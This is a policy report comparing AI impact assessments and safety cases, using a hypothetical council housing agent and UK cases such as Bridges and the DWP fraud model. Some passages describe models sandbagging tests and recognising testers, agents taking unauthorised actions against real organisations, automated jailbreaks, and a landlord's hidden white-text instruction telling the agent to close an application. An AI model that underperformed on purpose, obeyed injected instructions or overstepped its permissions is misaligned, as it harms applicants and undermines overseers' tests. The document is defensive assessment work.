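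The argument has three levels. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system, who bears the risk and whether this is fair. The middle level is a safety argument about the whole system in its setting. The lowest level is an argument about the model, for which a team can use AMLAS. In the hospital, the test on old X-rays belongs to the lowest level and the radiologist's four-hour rule to the middle one. If eight of the ten misplaced X-rays belong to women, the software could pass at the lower two levels and still fail at the top one.

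Habli and colleagues extend the argument to frontier models, paying particular attention to dangerous behaviour that emerges from advanced capabilities and to the open-ended settings in which people use them. The three levels are hardest to join for these models. For the X-ray software, the hospital can ask one supplier for the missing evidence. If the hospital uses a general-purpose chatbot to summarise patients' records, it has the evidence about night shifts, but the evidence about training is held by an American company that does not know the hospital exists. Someone would have to make both of them contribute what the BIG argument requires.

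### Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Developers of frontier models took up safety cases later, and mostly began with the model. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues argue that governments and companies should adopt them because an explicit argument is easier to check for gaps than a collection of test results, and because a developer can change the argument as models and safeguards change, which is harder with a fixed list of rules. They thought developers could already write rudimentary cases, but that cases for future models would probably need significant research breakthroughs.

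The simplest case is that a model is not capable of causing the harm, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, wrote a template of this inability argument for cyberattacks. Stripped of its boxes, it runs as follows:

1. Any cyberattack that the model could make possible is either of a known kind or of a new kind.
2. The developer watches for new kinds after release, and would revise the case or withdraw the model before they did unacceptable harm.
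3. For known kinds, the developer has identified the ways in which the model could help an attacker and tested at least the easiest. A model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
4. The test tasks are good substitutes for real attacks, and the pass marks correspond to real levels of skill.
5. The model stays below the pass mark. For example, it cannot help a technical person with no cyber expertise to perform as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity.
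6. The testers brought out the model's full ability, so neither poor tools nor deliberate underperformance made it look weaker than it is.
7. The model therefore does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

The first premise is true by definition. The third is more doubtful than it looks, because what is easy for people is not always easy for a model. A model could fail to write a convincing email to a bank clerk and still find a flaw in the bank's software. The defeaters Goemans and colleagues list include that a company has an incentive to choose tasks its model does badly, and that intelligence services may keep some attack methods secret. They suggest outside review of the tasks and cooperation with national cyber authorities.

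Developers can no longer use the fifth premise for the most capable models. The template's example sets the threshold at apprentice level, but The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles in April 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over AISI's hardest simulated network in every run. A developer could raise the threshold, but it would then have to make a different case, arguing that expert-level help is an acceptable risk.

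The sixth premise has also become harder to defend. Newer models keep getting better results when given more computing power, so testers cannot easily show that they have reached the limit of what a model can do. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that current models could deliberately hide their abilities. AISI has since found that models can do so when told to. It also reported in April 2026 that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator. A model that can tell who is testing it has at least one of the things it would need to hide its abilities, though none of this shows that models have done so in AISI's tests.

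The second premise depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, although Goemans and colleagues note that it would have strong commercial reasons not to. It cannot recall a model whose weights it has published. The premise also holds only if harm develops slowly enough for someone to notice and respond.

The template is also explicitly limited to people who attack with a model's help, because it treats attacks by AI systems acting on their own as speculative. In July 2026, agents in an AISI test took unauthorised action against real organisations, and AISI has since published an analysis of why the model Mythos 5 did so. A cyber safety case written today would need a branch for models that attack without being asked to.

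The inability argument is still useful for smaller models and for harms that models cannot yet cause. In August 2024, AISI considered capability tests sufficient for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the abilities needed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out an inability case first and turns to safeguards once a model has the dangerous ability.

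### Arguing that safeguards are enough

A developer whose model could help with serious harm has to argue that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), co-written by AISI staff, sets out such an argument for a hypothetical developer. In the example, the model refuses harmful requests, filters check its inputs and outputs, and the developer bans suspicious accounts and pays people who report ways round the safeguards.

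The top claim is that the model does not add more than a certain amount of expected harm. It depends on the claims that the model could exceed this amount only by helping novices along one particular route to harm, and that the safeguards keep this help small enough. A further claim is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place as long as people use the model.

To support the claim about safeguards, the developer pays a red team to get round them. The team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so instead of banning members, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

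The developer then estimates what this delay does to the risk. If *a* is the number of serious attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one and *p* is the average chance of success, then

risk = *a* × *D* × *p*

Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt and each gives up after 60 days. Time spent evading safeguards does not bring an attacker closer to success, so someone who loses 30 of the 60 days to safeguards has the same chance of success as someone who works for 30 days with an unprotected model. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model.

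| Situation | Days of useful work | Chance of success | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 60 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Model without safeguards | 60 | 10% | 2 |
| Model with safeguards | 30 | 4% | 0.8 |

The safeguards prevent more than half of the successful attacks, but the model still adds 0.6 a year. If the limit is 0.5, the developer has to improve the safeguards before release. The calculation converts the red team's hours into an estimate of harm, which a list of successful jailbreaks cannot do. (The printed formula for the risk with no model contains the success rate for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would make safeguards look as if they turned a dangerous model into a benefit.)

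After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, including on black markets and social media. If the estimated risk is heading for the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden discovery that defeats every safeguard. In the simulation, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because attackers need time to use the discovery. But the settings are illustrative, so a real developer would have to justify its own.

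The developer's one-month deadline is the most outdated part of the case. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice and leave open how to handle faster threats. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took less than a day to take over AISI's simulated network. If its safeguards failed, an attacker could finish weeks before the deadline. The example may still suit biological threats, where laboratory work takes time, but a cyber case for the latest models would need safeguards that the developer can repair within hours, or several independent ones that are unlikely to fail together.

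Automation is also a problem for the red team's timings. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If the right program cuts evasion from 30 days to one for anyone who has it, the attackers in the example have 59 days of useful work and almost the full 10% chance of success. The developer should therefore test what happens when an attacker buys or copies someone else's method, as Clymer and colleagues recommend.

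The evidence at the bottom of the tree is a less obvious weakness. Four of the entries consist only of the words "Expert assessment", including those for the uplift model's assumptions and its estimates. Experts are often the best source available, but a reader cannot tell whether they agreed or how much they knew. Clymer and colleagues admit that the estimates are highly uncertain but still prefer an uncertain model to none. That preference is reasonable if the developer publishes the range of the experts' answers and shows whether the conclusion still holds at the pessimistic end. In the example above, somewhat more pessimistic estimates would be enough to reach a limit of one extra attack a year.

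### Safety from the start of development

Feakins and colleagues object that most frontier safety cases start too late. A developer trains a model, tests it and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing unacceptable. Aircraft engineers test how an engine copes with birds, but a plane is safe mainly because of decisions made throughout its design. Feakins and colleagues fear that frontier developers will repeat the mistake of paper safety unless they start their safety cases earlier.

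The paper's example covers two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that deceives its developer about its aims. The developer has to show what it did about each during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, it would start with the training data. The dataset is too large for it to remove everything relevant, so it would train the model to refuse, add further training for the requests that still get through, and record who accepts the remaining risk.

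They also criticise details of the template by Goemans and colleagues, such as a claim about new kinds of cyberattack that is backed by evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough. The missing argument matters because evidence that a company monitors its model does not establish that it would recognise an attack nobody has seen before, and an explicit argument would have had to address that gap.

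The criticism is fair, though the comparison with aircraft has limits. An engineer can calculate how a thicker turbine blade will behave, but nobody can predict as accurately how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour, so evidence from development can't replace tests. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training by someone else might undo it. A safety case for such a model could include the filter as evidence if it also includes tests of what happens when somebody tries to train the missing knowledge back in.

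Starting early also helps with hazards that nobody has thought of, though it does not solve the problem. No one can show that a list of dangers is complete, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that dealing with this uncertainty may be the core challenge for frontier safety cases. A developer can look for dangers systematically, ask outsiders to add to the list, release a model to a few users first and watch how they use it. It should also record in advance what would make the case invalid, such as a new jailbreak, a better tool for running agents or a large fall in the price of computing. Buhl and colleagues say more research is needed on when and how to update a case after release. An expiry date for each case would be sensible for models that developers replace every few months.

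### Stating confidence

In the frontier templates, a claim is either supported or not, but people are rarely certain. Goemans and colleagues suggest giving each claim a probability and using these to calculate the probability of the top claim. Suppose a case needs five independent claims to be true, each given a probability of 90%. The chance that all five are true is 0.9 to the power of five, or about 59%. Most readers would probably expect a higher figure.

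However, the claims in a safety case are rarely independent. If the testers used poor tools, several test results could be wrong for the same reason. Depending on how the claims are connected, the chance that all five are true could be from 50% to 90%. The top claim could also be true even if one of the five is false, for example because no one tries to misuse the model. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding the weakest claims than for producing a single overall figure.

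In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues instead mark the points in an argument where a reader needs a further reason for confidence, such as how the team managed its data, and attach a separate argument there. This avoids invented percentages and shows a reviewer where to look. But someone deciding whether to release a model still needs to know whether "confident" means 80% or 99.9%, particularly if the harm would be catastrophic. For such harms, a developer should give a range, even if it is very wide, and explain which evidence would change it.

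### Assurance cases for fairness and rights

The notation can also be used for goals other than safety. In the Turing's 2021 proposal for HUDERIA, Leslie, Burr and colleagues wanted project teams to finish with an assurance case for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The team would set goals, such as fairness or explainability, state which properties the system and the project need in order to meet them, and collect evidence. If the impact assessment found a danger, such as one to people fleeing violence, the assurance case would have to show that the team had dealt with it.

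The Council of Europe left this part out, but the Turing developed the idea into the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, a free, open-source website where teams build and share such cases. A team starts a case with a goal, then adds context, a strategy, claims about the system's properties, and evidence for each claim. Teams can also reuse the structure of someone else's case.

For the housing tool, the goal might be to rank people who have fled a violent partner fairly. One claim could be that the tool ranks them too low no more than twice as often as other applicants. In the council's trial, it ranked 15 of 60 such households too low, or 25%. If the figure for everyone else is 5%, the claim is false and the council has to change the tool. Another claim could be that applicants get an explanation they understand, which the council could test by asking 20 of them to explain their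 own rank. A third could be that an officer corrects mistakes within a day.

Fairness is harder to argue for than safety because people disagree about the goal. The council may regard an error rate twice as high for one group as for another as fair, while a domestic abuse charity may regard any difference as unfair when lives are at stake. More evidence will not settle this, but an assurance case at least lets the charity see the chosen definition and object to it. The council should agree the top claim with the people concerned before it collects evidence, because if it writes the claim afterwards, it can choose whichever definition of fairness the tool already meets.

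A shared structure can also lead a team to miss problems. Another council's case might include no claim about gaps in address histories because its records contain no addresses. A team that copied that tree and filled in every box would produce a case that looks complete but omits the problem that matters most. The platform cannot detect this, and no council has to show its case to anyone with the power to reject it.

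## One system assessed by each method

The institutes designed their methods for different kinds of system, so their own examples don't show whether two methods would lead to different conclusions about the same system. Applying each method to one invented system makes any differences easier to see.

A council receives 3,000 applications a year for emergency housing. In 600 of them, somebody needs a bed the same night. The council wants an AI agent to read each application, mark it as urgent or not, and write to the applicant. The agent can also close an application if the applicant doesn't reply within seven days. A British supplier has built the agent on a frontier model from an American developer.

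Two senior officers re-read last year's applications to identify the urgent ones, and the supplier then runs the agent on all the applications. The council's officers missed 42 of the 600 urgent applications, and the agent misses 24. But among the 60 urgent applications written in limited English, the officers missed 6 and the agent misses 12.

### What each assessor would find

If the council's project team used HUDERIA, it would look at the agent as part of the housing service. It would consult lawyers and data staff, and could choose to consult applicants. It would probably notice the results for people with limited English, because it would be looking for unequal effects. The Council of Europe's risk factors include techniques that can give different outputs for the same input, so the team might submit one application ten times and find that the agent marks it as urgent only seven times.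 Another risk factor concerns the rights of the people who operate a system, so the team would also consider the housing officers. The team could not see how the developer had tested the model, but it could record this gap, because insufficient evaluation is also a risk factor.

For an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA), the supplier would describe best-case and worst-case scenarios for the agent and discuss them with a panel of people who have been homeless. In its guide for applicants, the Ada Lovelace Institute expects the exercises to be useful outside the NHS with some amendments, provided the accountability mechanism also changes. The council cannot withhold scans, as the NHS can, but it could make the contract depend on a committee's approval. A panel member might ask where the agent sends its letters and learn that they go to the address on the form, which may be a home the applicant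 shares with a violent partner. Counting missed applications would not reveal this problem. But the panel could not tell how often the agent misses someone, or that it does worse with applicants who have limited English.

The council would carry out a Good Work assessment with its housing officers and their union. Officers now spend part of the day on simple tasks, such as asking for a missing tenancy agreement. If the agent takes these over, officers will deal with people in distress all day, and may have to answer for letters they did not write. They might also mention that applicants who sleep in cars often miss their post, so the seven-day rule would close the cases of some of the neediest people. The assessment is about the officers' jobs, so the council would learn this only by chance. If the staff were content, the council could complete the assessment without learning anything about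 the 12 missed applicants.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) would test the underlying model, probably before the council knew the model existed. It would consult cyber specialists and biologists, but no applicants or housing officers. Its results on viruses would hardly matter to the council, but a test of unauthorised actions would, because a model that oversteps its instructions in a simulation might also open records it does not need or close applications it should leave alone. AISI would never see the letters, and it could not tell how likely such actions are with the supplier's software and the council's permissions.

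In a safety case, the supplier would have to argue that the agent is safe enough for this council. The supplier might claim that an officer reads every application marked as non-urgent on the day it arrives. A reviewer could then ask for trial records and find that applications sent after three o'clock on a Friday wait until Monday. But if the top claim covers only missed applications, the supplier can write a complete and convincing case without mentioning the letters.

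### How the methods differ

| | HUDERIA | Ada Lovelace Institute's AIA | Good Work assessment | AISI's evaluations | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | A system in its setting | A proposed system and its effects on patients and the public | Software that affects people's work | A model, with and without safeguards | A system in a stated setting, or a model |
| Moment | From planning to switching off | Before access to data, then after two years or a major change | Before and during use | Before and after release | During development, before use and after changes |
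| Assessor | The project team or an authority | The applicant, a public panel and a committee | The employer, with its workers | AISI's staff | The developer or operator, ideally with an independent reviewer |
| Interests counted | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Patients and the public | Workers | National security and public safety | Those named in the top claim |
| Kind of evidence | Documents, answers to questions, sometimes consultation | Scenarios and discussion | Suppliers' answers, an audit, workers' experience | Test results, transcripts, studies with volunteers | Anything that supports a claim |
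| Output | Assessment and mitigation plan | Completed template and an account of the workshop | Documented assessment and a workplace forum | Findings for developers and governments | A structured argument |
| Publication | "Where appropriate" | If the committee grants access | At least to the workers involved | In part | Varies; often only to a reviewer or regulator |
| Decision attached | None that binds anyone | Access to NHS scans | None that binds the employer | None that binds the developer | Permission to operate in some industries, but none for this agent |

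*A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) found similar variety among 38 documents that give practical guidance on assessing the impact of AI, selected from 181. The review stopped collecting documents in September 2021, before most of the methods in the table existed, though the 38 include earlier work from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Institute for the Future of Work and the Turing. Human rights were the most frequent topic, and effects on employment came up only once or twice. A council that picked one of the 38 at random would therefore have been far more likely to consider its applicants' rights than its officers' jobs. Only one document distinguished between short-, medium- and long-term risks.

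The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) finds that risk and impact assessments mostly have the same five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning what to do about them, monitoring them and communicating the results. They differ mainly in how assessors carry out these steps, who takes part, which impacts the assessors consider and how accountable they are. In the housing case, these differences would matter most when the assessors rank the risks, because the supplier might be most concerned about a lawsuit, the officers about their workload and the applicants about having to sleep on the street.

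Little research examines what happens when people apply several methods to the same system. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students work in teams, and each team completed one of three impact assessments for one of two imagined generative AI systems. The researchers found preliminary evidence that the exercise can change how people see a system's risks and how much responsibility they think AI experts have for addressing them. But the study measured students' opinions, so it doesn't show which method uncovers the most harm, which a council choosing a method would want to know.

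### Does the risk lie in the model or in its use?

The letters are the best argument that risk comes from how a model is used. The model can write a clear, accurate and polite letter and still put somebody in danger. A better model would not solve this problem, but the council can solve it by asking every applicant for a safe way to contact them.

The best argument for assessing the model is a different danger, which is that it may follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads. For example, a landlord could send in a reference for a tenant he is evicting, with white text telling the agent to close the application. If the model follows the instruction, every council that uses it has the same weakness, and none of them can retrain the model. The developer or AISI could find the weakness once on behalf of all the councils.

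The council still controls how much damage the landlord can do, because it sets the agent's permissions. If the agent cannot close an application without an officer's approval, the hidden instruction achieves little. These permissions matter more than the model's test scores in this case, but the scores would matter more for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### Can experts judge harm without the people affected?

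People who need a bed tonight are unlikely to attend a workshop. A panel of a dozen also cannot represent 3,000 applicants, and its members may worry most about problems they have had themselves. An experienced officer or a domestic abuse charity would probably have spotted the problem with the letters. Nearly everyone except the people who analysed the data would have missed the agent's errors with applicants who had limited English.

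However, this works only with the right experts. The supplier's team may include only software engineers, and a list of rights would not necessarily help them. *Do human rights frameworks identify AI's problems?* (2025) suggests that frameworks that are too formal, closed and rigid may make it harder to represent current and new problems with AI. HUDERIA covers privacy and physical integrity, and the danger of the letters clearly belongs under both once somebody has pointed it out. But neither heading would lead an engineer to consider that someone else might open the letters.

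The people affected may also know better than experts how bad a harm is. An expert might rate a week's delay as minor for someone who is staying with friends, while a former applicant may remember that the friends wanted them to leave after three days. The council could pay former applicants to take part, so that people in the middle of a crisis don't have to, and should do this before experts decide which risks deserve attention. Experts should still estimate how often each harm happens.

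### Must assessors measure a harm for it to count?

The agent's results show why engineers insist on measurement. The agent missed twice as many people with limited English as the officers did, but this finding is based on only 60 applications. If the agent and the officers were equally good with this group and never missed the same person, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in four. The supplier could reasonably object to losing the contract over it.

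Assessors can also measure impact once a system is in use. Stahl and colleagues cite Berk's study of a parole board that had started using computer forecasts. Berk examined whether the forecasts changed the share and kinds of prisoners the board released, and arrests after release. The board had introduced the forecasts gradually, so Berk had a group of cases for comparison. The council could likewise give the agent a random half of the applications at first. It could then compare how many people in each half get a bed the same night, who they are, and how many are sleeping rough a month later.

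This would be a bad method for assessing the letters. Suppose the agent writes to 90 people a year who live with a violent partner, and one such letter in 300 leads to an assault. The letters would cause about three assaults over ten years. But there is an 86% chance that none would happen during a six-month trial, and the council might conclude that the letters are safe. More generally, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) points out that impact assessments rely on qualitative or observational data about complex, prolonged processes, which makes it difficult to show what caused what.

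How much evidence the council needs depends on what it wants to do. Adding a question about safe contact to the form takes almost no effort, so a plausible account of how a letter could lead to an assault is reason enough to add one. The council would need better evidence to reject the agent in favour of officers who miss more people overall.

Qualitative findings can also change what an organisation does. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) describes an assessment that used diagrams of how information moves between people and software in a municipality's recruitment process. Three months later, staff reported new checkpoints and documentation routines, but this does not show that recruitment became fairer.

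People without statistical training can help choose what to measure. *Participatory Methodology to Assess the Impacts of Artificial Intelligence in urban contexts* (Munares Sanchez, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in Valencia that tested a method for identifying impacts and developing indicators to monitor them. The workshop involved 26 stakeholders and covered transport, tourism and waste management. In the housing case, former applicants might suggest counting letters sent to an unsafe address. These are common enough to measure within weeks, whereas assaults are too rare.

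### Who has to prove what?

In a safety case, the supplier has to show that the agent is safe enough for people with limited English. Sixty applications are too few to show this, so the council would not use the agent for this group yet. In most impact assessments, work on a system continues unless somebody finds a problem. Stahl and colleagues found that most of the documents they reviewed start with the benefits of AI and present the assessment as a way to keep these while managing the downsides. They also found little mention of penalties for organisations that skip the assessment. If the council takes this approach, it will probably use the agent unless someone objects.

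The supplier can reply that nobody ever wrote a safety case for the officers, who miss 42 urgent applications a year, and that demanding proof only for the agent in effect exempts the officers from the same test. If the council waits a year for better evidence, it will miss 18 more urgent applications than it would with the agent.

The burden should still fall on the supplier, which earns money from the agent and knows most about it. But a fair standard would be that the agent serves each group of applicants at least as well as the officers do now. In the meantime, the council could get much of the benefit without relying on the agent's judgement alone if officers kept reading every application and the agent could add to the cases they mark as urgent but not remove any. On last year's figures, the two together would miss at most 18 people, 6 with limited English and 12 others, assuming officers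 read as carefully as before. This arrangement saves officers no reading time, so it will not appeal to a council that mainly wants to cut staff.

### Combining the methods

The methods are easiest to combine in a safety case, because it can include almost any kind of evidence. The council could take the top claim from its rights assessment, replacing "the agent is safe enough" with "the agent leaves no group of applicants worse off than now, and an officer will review any decision on request". The panel would add dangers that the supplier had missed, such as the letters. Officers taking part in the Good Work assessment could say whether they have time to check the agent's decisions. Tests by AISI or the developer would help support a claim that the model stays within its permissions.

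Testers can also design an evaluation around a particular right. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) proposes a framework for doing this with generative AI and uses political news journalism as its case study. For the housing agent, testers could take 300 urgent applications in fluent English, have people with limited English rewrite them with the same facts, and compare the agent's answers. This would isolate the effect of language, and the council would no longer have to draw conclusions from 60 applications.

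Carrying out all five assessments separately would be a lot of work. The Council of Europe lets teams cite other assessments as supporting documents, but these "do not replace or merge with" HUDERIA. Privacy professionals interviewed for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) were already worried about the growing number of assessments. One spoke of "assessment fatigue", and others mentioned paperwork and overlapping laws. Some discussed using the data protection assessment as a baseline for the rest. The council could likewise write one description of the agent, its data and the people it affects, and use it for all five methods.

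### Tests that the council cannot see

Even with all five methods, the safety case would only weakly support the claim that the model ignores instructions hidden in documents, because the evidence comes largely from the developer's own tests. The council's contract is with the supplier, which may know only what the developer has published. The housing department would not see AISI's unpublished findings either.

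The council can do some testing itself. If the supplier hides instructions in 200 old applications and the agent obeys none of them, the council can be 95% confident that the agent would obey fewer than 1.5% of similar instructions. But a determined landlord can keep trying wording that nobody tested. The result also becomes unreliable when the developer replaces the model, which could happen a few months into a three-year contract.

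The council should therefore insist on notice of any change to the model, and on the right to repeat the tests and switch the agent off if it fails them. One council has little power to demand test results from an American company, though a group of councils buying together would have more. AISI could also publish a short summary for public bodies of how reliably each model keeps to its permissions. Until the council has such evidence, it should let the agent sort applications and draft letters, but officers should send the letters and close cases.

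## How assessments reach decisions about AI in public services and workplaces

No British law requires a council or an employer to use HUDERIA, an algorithmic impact assessment or a Good Work assessment. But several laws require them to consider some of the same risks, and an institute's method can help them do it. Most of these laws require an organisation to look for harm before it uses a system, but give it a lot of freedom to decide how to respond.

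### The duties that already exist

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | Any organisation planning a high-risk use of personal data | A written assessment before the work starts | A reprimand, a fine of up to £8.7 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, or an order to stop |
| Public sector equality duty | Public bodies, and companies carrying out public functions | "Due regard" to effects on equality | A court can declare the decision unlawful or cancel it |
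| Safeguards for automated decisions | Any organisation making significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | A complaint to the regulator or a court case |
| Algorithmic transparency record | Central government departments and some other public bodies | A public description of the tool, including its impact assessments | No legal penalty |

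Enforcement of data protection law ranges from reprimands to orders to stop using a technology. In 2023 a secondary school in Essex started taking canteen payments by facial recognition without first assessing the risks to its pupils. The regulator reprimanded the school in 2024 but did not fine it. In the same year, it ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. Serco had not shown why ID cards would be inadequate. The regulator objected to the scanning itself, so a completed risk assessment would not have prevented the order.

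The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the duty to carry out data protection assessments, which the previous government had planned to replace with a lighter duty. But it loosened the rules on automated decisions. Before the act, an organisation could leave a significant decision entirely to a computer only if the person had explicitly consented, a law authorised it or a contract made it necessary. Similar limits now apply only to decisions that use the most sensitive data, such as health records. For other decisions, the organisation only has to provide the four safeguards in the table.

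Suppose a council's AI agent closes an application for emergency housing without human involvement. The applicant then has the right to an explanation and to a decision by a person. If an officer approves the closure, the applicant has these rights only if the officer was not meaningfully involved. An officer who approves 200 closures an hour spends 18 seconds on each, which is hardly meaningful involvement, but the applicant has no way of knowing this. At a hearing in February 2026, Lord Murray, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, how anyone monitors the four safeguards in practice. Narayan offered to answer in writing (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

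Transparency records could help applicants find out that a computer was involved, but they are a matter of government policy and councils do not have to publish them. One such record, the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP's) *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes software the department uses to look for benefit fraud.

### Where an institute's method can meet a duty

Data protection law lists what an assessment must contain, but organisations can choose how to produce it. They must consider risks to people's rights and freedoms, which go beyond privacy, so a council could use HUDERIA or the Turing's stakeholder impact assessment to write that part. Organisations must also seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". An employer could do this through the meetings with staff and unions in a Good Work assessment, completing a large part of both assessments at once.

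The equality duty is less specific. Judges consider whether the people who made a decision first considered its effects seriously and with an open mind. A public body cannot delegate this. If a supplier gives the council a HUDERIA report, the council can use it as evidence, but councillors or officers still have to consider what it means for their applicants. In Scotland and Wales, regulations also require many public bodies to assess how new policies affect equality.

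Private employers have no equality duty, although they must not discriminate. The parts of a Good Work assessment that go beyond what data protection and health and safety law require are voluntary for them. In the warehouse example, the employer would not be legally required to assess how the shift software reduces pickers' weekly pay.

A public body can make a voluntary method obligatory by writing it into a contract, as the NHS planned to do with access to scans. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* cites about 1,500 current public sector AI contracts, worth a reported £3.35 billion. Narayan told the committee that the government's standard software contracts include mandatory clauses and a framework for managing risks to privacy, security and fairness, but he did not know whether anyone had assessed how well these work. Requiring suppliers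 to report error rates for each group of users would cost the government little. If a few large departments insisted on such a clause, most suppliers would have to start measuring those rates.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

In December 2017, Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was in a Cardiff shopping street where South Wales Police were scanning faces. Software compared each scan with a watchlist and deleted the scan if there was no match. Bridges took the force to court, lost in 2019 and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020.

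The court found fault with both the force's equality assessment and its data protection assessment. It held that the force had broken the equality duty by not trying to find out whether the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges thought this might be understandable, but it did not relieve the force of its duty. They were unconvinced by the argument that an officer checked every match before police approached anyone, because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

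The data protection assessment covered privacy but concluded that the trial did not violate the right to private life. The court held that it did, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to scan. The assessment had therefore failed to deal properly with the risks. Testing the software could not have revealed the problem, because it lay in the force's own rules. This is a good argument for methods that assess a system in use.

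Bridges lost on one point that matters for impact assessment. The court considered the intrusion on him slight, and held that the number of other people affected did not give it more weight. The force may have scanned about 500,000 faces. Under HUDERIA, the severity of a harm depends partly on how many people it affects, so an assessor could treat a slight intrusion on half a million people as more serious than the court did.

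The court declared the trial unlawful but did not ban the technology. The force changed its policies, and the National Physical Laboratory tested the software. In 2023 the laboratory reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex at the setting the police used, though at lower settings the software wrongly matched Black people more often. This testing should have been done before the trial, and it happened only because one man was willing to spend about two years in court. After the results were reported, the force resumed live facial recognition.

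### A fraud model that stayed in use

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested a machine-learning model for bias and then had to decide what to do about the result. DWP started using the model in 2021–22 to flag requests for Universal Credit advances that might be fraudulent. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants, who usually wait about five weeks for their first payment, can ask for an advance. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP trained the model on past claims and fraud referrals, and that a caseworker reviews every claim it flags.

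At first, DWP published only its conclusion that its fairness analysis raised no immediate concerns of discrimination. *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, explains that DWP withheld the details because they might help fraudsters understand the model. The charity later obtained the 11-page analysis under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

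In July 2025, DWP published a fuller analysis, the *Universal Credit Advances Model - Fairness Assessment*. It considered the disparities together with the scale of the fraud, the safeguards and the delays for claimants to judge whether the model was still a "reasonable and proportionate" way to prevent fraud. The law provides for this kind of judgement, because a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Bridges' case established that a public body has to look for bias, but a body that finds it can still try to justify it.

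The benefit to DWP is fairly small. DWP's most senior official told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, or at most about £700 for each of the roughly 7,000 requests it identified and staff then rejected (Civil Service World, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP paid out £0.8 billion in advances in 2024–25, and estimates that between nothing and £60 million of this was fraud or error. Most of the fall in fraud since 2020 came from other measures. The model may also deter some fraudsters, which the savings figure would not include.

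A better argument for the model is that it may spare genuine claimants. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the model is three times as good as manual sampling at identifying high-risk claims. For example, staff might reject 10 of every 100 requests they sample manually and 30 of every 100 that the model flags.

| | Checks needed to reject 7,000 requests | Genuine claimants delayed |
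|---|---|---|
| Manual sampling | 70,000 | 63,000 |
| Model | About 23,300 | About 16,300 |

If disabled people made 10% of the genuine requests, manual sampling would delay about 6,300 of them. To delay more, the model would have to select them almost four times as often as their share of genuine requests would imply. A disparity between groups can therefore exist even when every group is better off. But this holds only if DWP would otherwise have checked 70,000 requests. If it would have checked just 20,000, manual sampling would have delayed about 1,800 disabled people, and a much smaller disparity would leave them worse off. To judge the model, outsiders need to know how many genuine requests it flags in each group and what DWP would do without it.

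DWP was apparently still using the model in August 2026, when the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit, reported on its talks with the department. IMA (2026) accepts DWP's assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model and that the department has acted to identify and reduce inequalities. The evidence is classified, so the public cannot check it. Leaving out nationality also does not guarantee equal results, because other data, such as a short address history, could act as a proxy for it.

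In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and what the results were by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. The word "directly" matters because a caseworker reviews the claims a model flags before any investigation. That review may well prevent some mistakes, but it doesn't affect whose claims the caseworker sees, and DWP could have answered the question for flagged claims.

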